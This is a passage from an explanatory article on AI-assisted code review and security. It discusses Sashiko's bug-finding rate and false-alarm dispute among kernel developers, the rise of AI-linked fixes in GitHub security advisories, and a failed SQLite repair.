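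None of these studies tested whether a model is worse at reviewing its own code than another model's. Researchers could test this by having several models write the same programs and review one another's work. The answer matters commercially because Anthropic now sells AI that writes code and AI that reviews it. Its Claude Security product checks pull requests on GitHub, according to Smith (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*.

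A check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion is safer. For the theatre's greeting page, an automated test could submit a script as the name and see whether the browser runs it. The result would be the same whoever wrote the page.

### Could AI review make software safer overall?

Some developers think AI review will more than make up for the flaws that AI adds. Some of the best evidence comes from Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel. Its developers tested it on 1,000 recent changes that had introduced bugs human reviewers missed, and it found 53.6% of those bugs. It now reviews every submission to the kernel's main mailing list, and Google pays for the computing, according to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*.

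The test shows that AI can add to human review, but not that AI reviews code better than people do, because the test left out all the bugs that people had caught. The test by Yang and colleagues is stronger evidence for security, since developers had also merged all of its flawed changes. The models are also improving quickly. GPT-6-Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

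Kernel developers disagree about whether Sashiko is useful enough to justify its false alarms. Its documentation gives a false-alarm rate below 20%, based on limited manual checks. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, estimates 80% to 90%, while another developer in the same exchange trusts Sashiko more than human reviewers. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) reports that Andrew Morton wants to make Sashiko mandatory for changes to the kernel's memory management and cites a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objects that this is the share of reviews, not comments, that identify a real bug.

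The distinction could explain much of the disagreement between Morton and Kozlowski, and both could be right. Suppose 100 reviews contain five comments each, and 60 of the reviews include one correct comment while the other 40 include none. The hit rate is 60%, but 440 of the 500 comments, or 88%, are wrong.

AI also helps to repair flaws that have already reached users. Segal and colleagues found traces of AI in the commits cited by 469 security advisories that GitHub had reviewed. These advisories made up at most 1.1% of each month's reviewed advisories until November 2025, but 6% to 10% from July to September 2026. Just over half of the 469 concerned flaws of high or critical severity, about the same share as among other advisories from those months. Among the advisories whose commits credited AI directly, 68% had commits that named Claude.

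Counting unsigned AI work would raise the share, but some of the cited commits may contain only tests or related changes. The total is about six times the 78 vulnerabilities that the Vibe Security Radar had traced to AI tools by March, but this comparison makes AI look better than it should because all the repairs are recent, while many of the flaws are older.

More help with repairs is welcome given the backlog of published flaws, but Segal and colleagues didn't check whether the repairs worked. A failed repair can leave users believing they are safe. Seven of the cases Yang and colleagues collected are failed repairs. In one, a developer tried to stop the database program SQLite from reading past the end of a damaged archive. The new check allowed for 30 bytes instead of the 46 it needed, so the same attack still worked.
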